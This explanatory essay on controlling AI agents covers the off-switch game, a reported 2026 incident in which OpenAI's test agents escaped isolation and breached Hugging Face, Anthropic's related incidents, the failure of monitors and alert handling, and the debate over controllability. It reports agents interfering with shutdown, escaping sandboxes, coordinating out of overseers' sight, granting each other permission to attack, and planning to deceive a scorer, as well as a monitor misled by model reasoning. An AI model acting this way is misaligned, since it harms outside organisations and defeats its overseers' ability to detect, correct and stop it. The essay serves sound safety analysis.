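An agent told to book a train may have a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive, because it can't book the train once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues, describes a design that can remove this reason. The agent tries to do what a person wants but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

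Suppose the trip agent has found a non-refundable flight. The flight is worth +10 to the traveller if they are free that evening and −8 if they aren't, and the agent considers both equally likely. The average values of its three options are:

- **Buying the ticket at once:** 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1.
- **Switching itself off:** 0.
- **Deferring to the traveller:** 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, because the traveller knows whether they are free and stops the purchase if they aren't.

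The agent gains 4 points by leaving the traveller in control of the switch, but only because it is uncertain what the flight is worth. If it were sure the flight was worth 10, buying and deferring would both yield 10, and it would have no reason to prefer either.

The calculation assumes that the traveller always decides correctly, that waiting does no harm, and that the agent aims only to benefit the traveller. If the traveller decides wrongly with probability e, deferring yields 5 − 9e, which is still better than buying if e is below 4/9. But if the agent is 95% sure that the flight is good, buying yields 9.1 and deferring yields 9.5 − 9.9e, so deferring is worse if the traveller errs more than about 4% of the time.

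A confident agent therefore has a reason to bypass a fallible person, which benefits the person if the confidence is justified. In 2018 Ryan Carey pointed out that it may not be, because designers can make mistakes when they describe what people might want. An agent built on a mistaken description can become confident in the wrong goal and ignore the off switch when people need it.

The game also describes a kind of agent that companies don't currently build. Developers train language-model agents largely by rewarding completed tasks, which doesn't guarantee that an agent will treat a person's decision to stop it as useful information. In tests published in 2025, some language models interfered with their own shutdown to finish a task, although critics replied that ambiguous instructions about which order took priority could explain the results.

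### Agents that left their test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but they escaped and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case in which AI models broke into an uninvolved organisation's systems by themselves from start to finish.

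OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident partly to the test. The test had 898 tasks, 198 (22%) of which OpenAI's models had never solved. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a previously solved one. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they reasoned.

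About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety. Within hours, the agents had found a general way to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks as intended. But they had read the published description of the test and assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. They then spent days working on how to deceive the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to do this.

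OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Someone who knew their goal and the actual scoring rules would have concluded that they had nothing to gain from it. To predict an agent's actions from its goal, an observer also needs to know what information the agent is acting on, including any that is wrong.

Agents also took instructions from each other. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems outside its task, and paused. It continued after another agent posted a message giving it permission. OpenAI suspects that the unauthorised communication came from training agents to work together. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the others.

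### Why nobody saw it coming

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents breached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes one from June, and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) recounts how the company learned that its agents were responsible.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
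| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity | Staff on call decided that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity caused an outage | Security staff rebuilt the affected service, and testing resumed |
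| 11 July | Agents entered Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alert reported unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

In Chin and colleagues' terms, the control loop failed at sensing and deciding. The means of intervening still worked, since OpenAI could have ended the tests at any time. Different people held different pieces of the evidence, and rebuilding the service in July happened to erase the message board, which removed a visible sign of the problem but not its cause.

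Ramesh (2026) reports in *When the sandbox won't hold* that Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, saw another mistake in OpenAI's assessment of the risk only once, at the start of the test. A long task can create new risks as the agent gains new abilities, and Alabi argued that each such change should lead to a new assessment of whether the task should continue.

OpenAI already used software to monitor the written reasoning of many models in training and most of its internal programming agents, but not in these tests. It later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate probably overstates how well the monitoring would work in future incidents, because OpenAI had used what it knew about this one to improve its monitors' detection of such behaviour.

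Alerts also help only if people act on them, and most alerts about rare events are false. Suppose agents misbehave seriously in 100 of a million runs, and a monitor catches 99% of these but also flags 1% of the harmless runs. It raises 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about one alarm in a hundred is real. Staff who have investigated dozens of false alarms may come to expect the next one to be false too. This version of Bainbridge's problem may occur even with a monitor that looks very accurate.

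When an alert is in the most severe category, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes a missed warning less likely but interrupts more harmless work. The company also began rewarding agents in training for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. If that works, it will reduce the pressure that made impossible tasks so risky.

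### How far the independent report can settle the matter

OpenAI's report and the independent one agree on the main events but differ in scope. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, concentrating on 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier training, the effectiveness of safeguards, and the company's own investigation. The explanation of why nobody foresaw the attack therefore comes mostly from OpenAI, and the independent investigators did not check it.

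METR and Redwood took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators could not question the model responsible for about 95% of the activity. The records were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was responsible for most or all of the remaining 5%. These agents made mistakes that took time to discover, and the investigators could not rule out that some of the agents' analysis was deliberately misleading.

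Even so, the independent report corrected many people's assumption that the agents were trying to steal the answers. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had thought so too. She had also expected to find that a few agents had broken out, and Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes her surprise at the number involved. Specialists in AI risk can therefore foresee that such an incident might happen and still misjudge its size and the agents' purpose, even after it has happened.

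### Anthropic's review and its revision

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of them, a Claude model had gained access to an outside organisation's real systems. Four of the six runs attacked the same target, so there were three incidents in all. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake left them connected. The first two organisations Anthropic got in touch with had not noticed the attacks.

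The search missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. A search on this scale is possible only with AI, so its result depends on how well one Claude model recognises misconduct by another.

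In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, and the company took this to be why the models attacked. By September Anthropic thought that the models had interpreted the evidence with a bias towards continuing, and that they had acted recklessly. It acknowledged that it should not have made strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model wrote.

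Experiments supported the new diagnosis. Researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from midway points in its run and changed the evidence it received. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence left no doubt that the systems were real.

In July, Anthropic said it was cautiously optimistic, partly because an internal research model had stopped its attack after concluding that its target was real. When researchers used the same method to rerun the model from the middle of that run, it continued the attack in most cases. The original decision to stop may therefore have been luck, which researchers can't tell from a single run when an agent behaves differently each time.

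In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. All three models first stated, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation, so the figures may not carry over to real systems. The tests also showed that a monitor that read the models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it too accepted the model's arguments that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught such behaviour.

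### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Many reports described OpenAI's agents as having "gone rogue". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, rejects the phrase because it attributes autonomy and intent to software. In her view, this lets the company present its products as unstoppable and avoid responsibility for skipping basic engineering. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, similarly blames the models' escape on a company that switched off its own safeguards and set up its containment badly.

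That description fits Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's. Anthropic's models used an internet connection that was open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents got past barriers by combining several previously unknown flaws. Klonick wrote in July, before the detailed reports appeared. The reports did confirm much of her criticism, including that OpenAI had run the tests without protections it gives its customers.

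The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) defends calling the agents "rogue" on the grounds that they acted without any person's knowledge or approval. It also notes that they kept running on OpenAI's computers and did not copy themselves elsewhere. In this sense, "rogue" describes a failure of human control and doesn't imply that the agents have a will. Another article from the same organisation instead calls the incident a normal accident, Perrow's term for failures that follow from a system's complexity and speed.

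The choice of words matters mostly because different words suggest different remedies. The day after OpenAI's announcement, two members of the US Congress presented a bill that would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down and to report safety incidents. Klonick objects that a shutdown requirement treats the machine's power as the problem, and she would prefer outside audits, liability and mandatory reporting. The incident supports her on this point, because OpenAI could already shut its agents down but did not know that it needed to. The bill's reporting rules therefore address the failure more directly than its shutdown requirement does.

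### What makes agents easier or harder to control

The same model can behave very differently in another setting. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into surrounding systems during the test could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the harness and instructions of the public ChatGPT product. People who deploy an agent therefore strongly influence its conduct, but safety results from one setup are weak evidence about another.

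Models also differ in what makes them stop. When researchers at Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised its attack on a real company, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, while clues that the systems were real hardly changed Mythos 5's behaviour. In the simulated incident, the two newer models took severely harmful actions less than half as often as Mythos 5, so the risk can differ greatly between models from the same company. A buyer may therefore be able to reduce it by choosing a different model, without a new way to control AI.

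Even a low rate of misconduct is a problem across many runs. If each run has an independent 1% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one of 100 runs involves cheating is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Most such cheating may be harmless, but where agents can communicate, one that cheats can pass its method to all the others. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and one agent's request for help started the main message board.

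Contact with other agents can also change what an agent does. METR and Redwood found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing quickly joined it. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected its results to be widely useful and were inclined to help their peers. Some deliberately ended their own runs, giving up the chance to solve their task, to gather information about the scorer for the others. Testers who examine one agent at a time can't observe such behaviour.

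Agents serving different people can each follow their user's wishes perfectly and still produce a combined result that none of the users wants. For example, if a hundred travellers' agents each reserve three trains in case plans change, the trains fill up with reservations, most of which will go unused. No traveller can prevent this by controlling their own agent better, but the railway could by charging for reservations.

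These two problems need different measures. A company can assign responsibilities within its own team of agents, but agents with different owners need common rules, much as the traders' programs in the Flash Crash needed an exchange that could halt trading. The agents at OpenAI had no legitimate coordinator because nobody had intended them to form a team.

### Whether full control is possible

Some researchers doubt that anyone will ever rule out misconduct by agents, even if its rate can be reduced. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because anyone who could control that could also control simpler systems.

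Even if nobody can control the hardest case, simpler systems may still be controllable, and Yampolskiy agrees that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is. He leaves the cases in between, which include today's agents, to later work. His argument also depends on his view that only complete safety is enough when human survival is at stake, since people might get only one chance. Airliners don't meet that standard either, but engineers have made them safer by studying crashes. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether serious AI failures will come early enough, and be small enough, for people to learn from them.

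Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but which nobody treats as a separate species. They offer this as a description of current AI, a forecast for the foreseeable future, and advice on how to treat it. In the critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens summarises their view as one in which control rests mainly with people and organisations, whose work will increasingly consist of supervising AI. The essay objects that controlling AI will require technical breakthroughs, and that a slow spread through the economy doesn't make a technology normal.

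The incidents of 2026 give each side some support. Better isolation, working monitors and clear rules for handling alerts would probably have prevented or shortened them, as the normal-technology view suggests. However, Anthropic could not find a single cause of its models' biased reasoning, and that reasoning misled a monitor, a problem that does not arise with technologies such as electricity. Control also delayed training. OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold in late August.

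Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can have more or less of it, and can lose it at one level while keeping it at another. They argue that AI far less capable than a superintelligence can cause people to lose some control, even if the AI gains none itself. In July 2026, for instance, Hugging Face lost control of some of its servers to agents it had never chosen to run. It could lock the agents out but not switch them off. OpenAI, which could have switched them off, did not know they were there.
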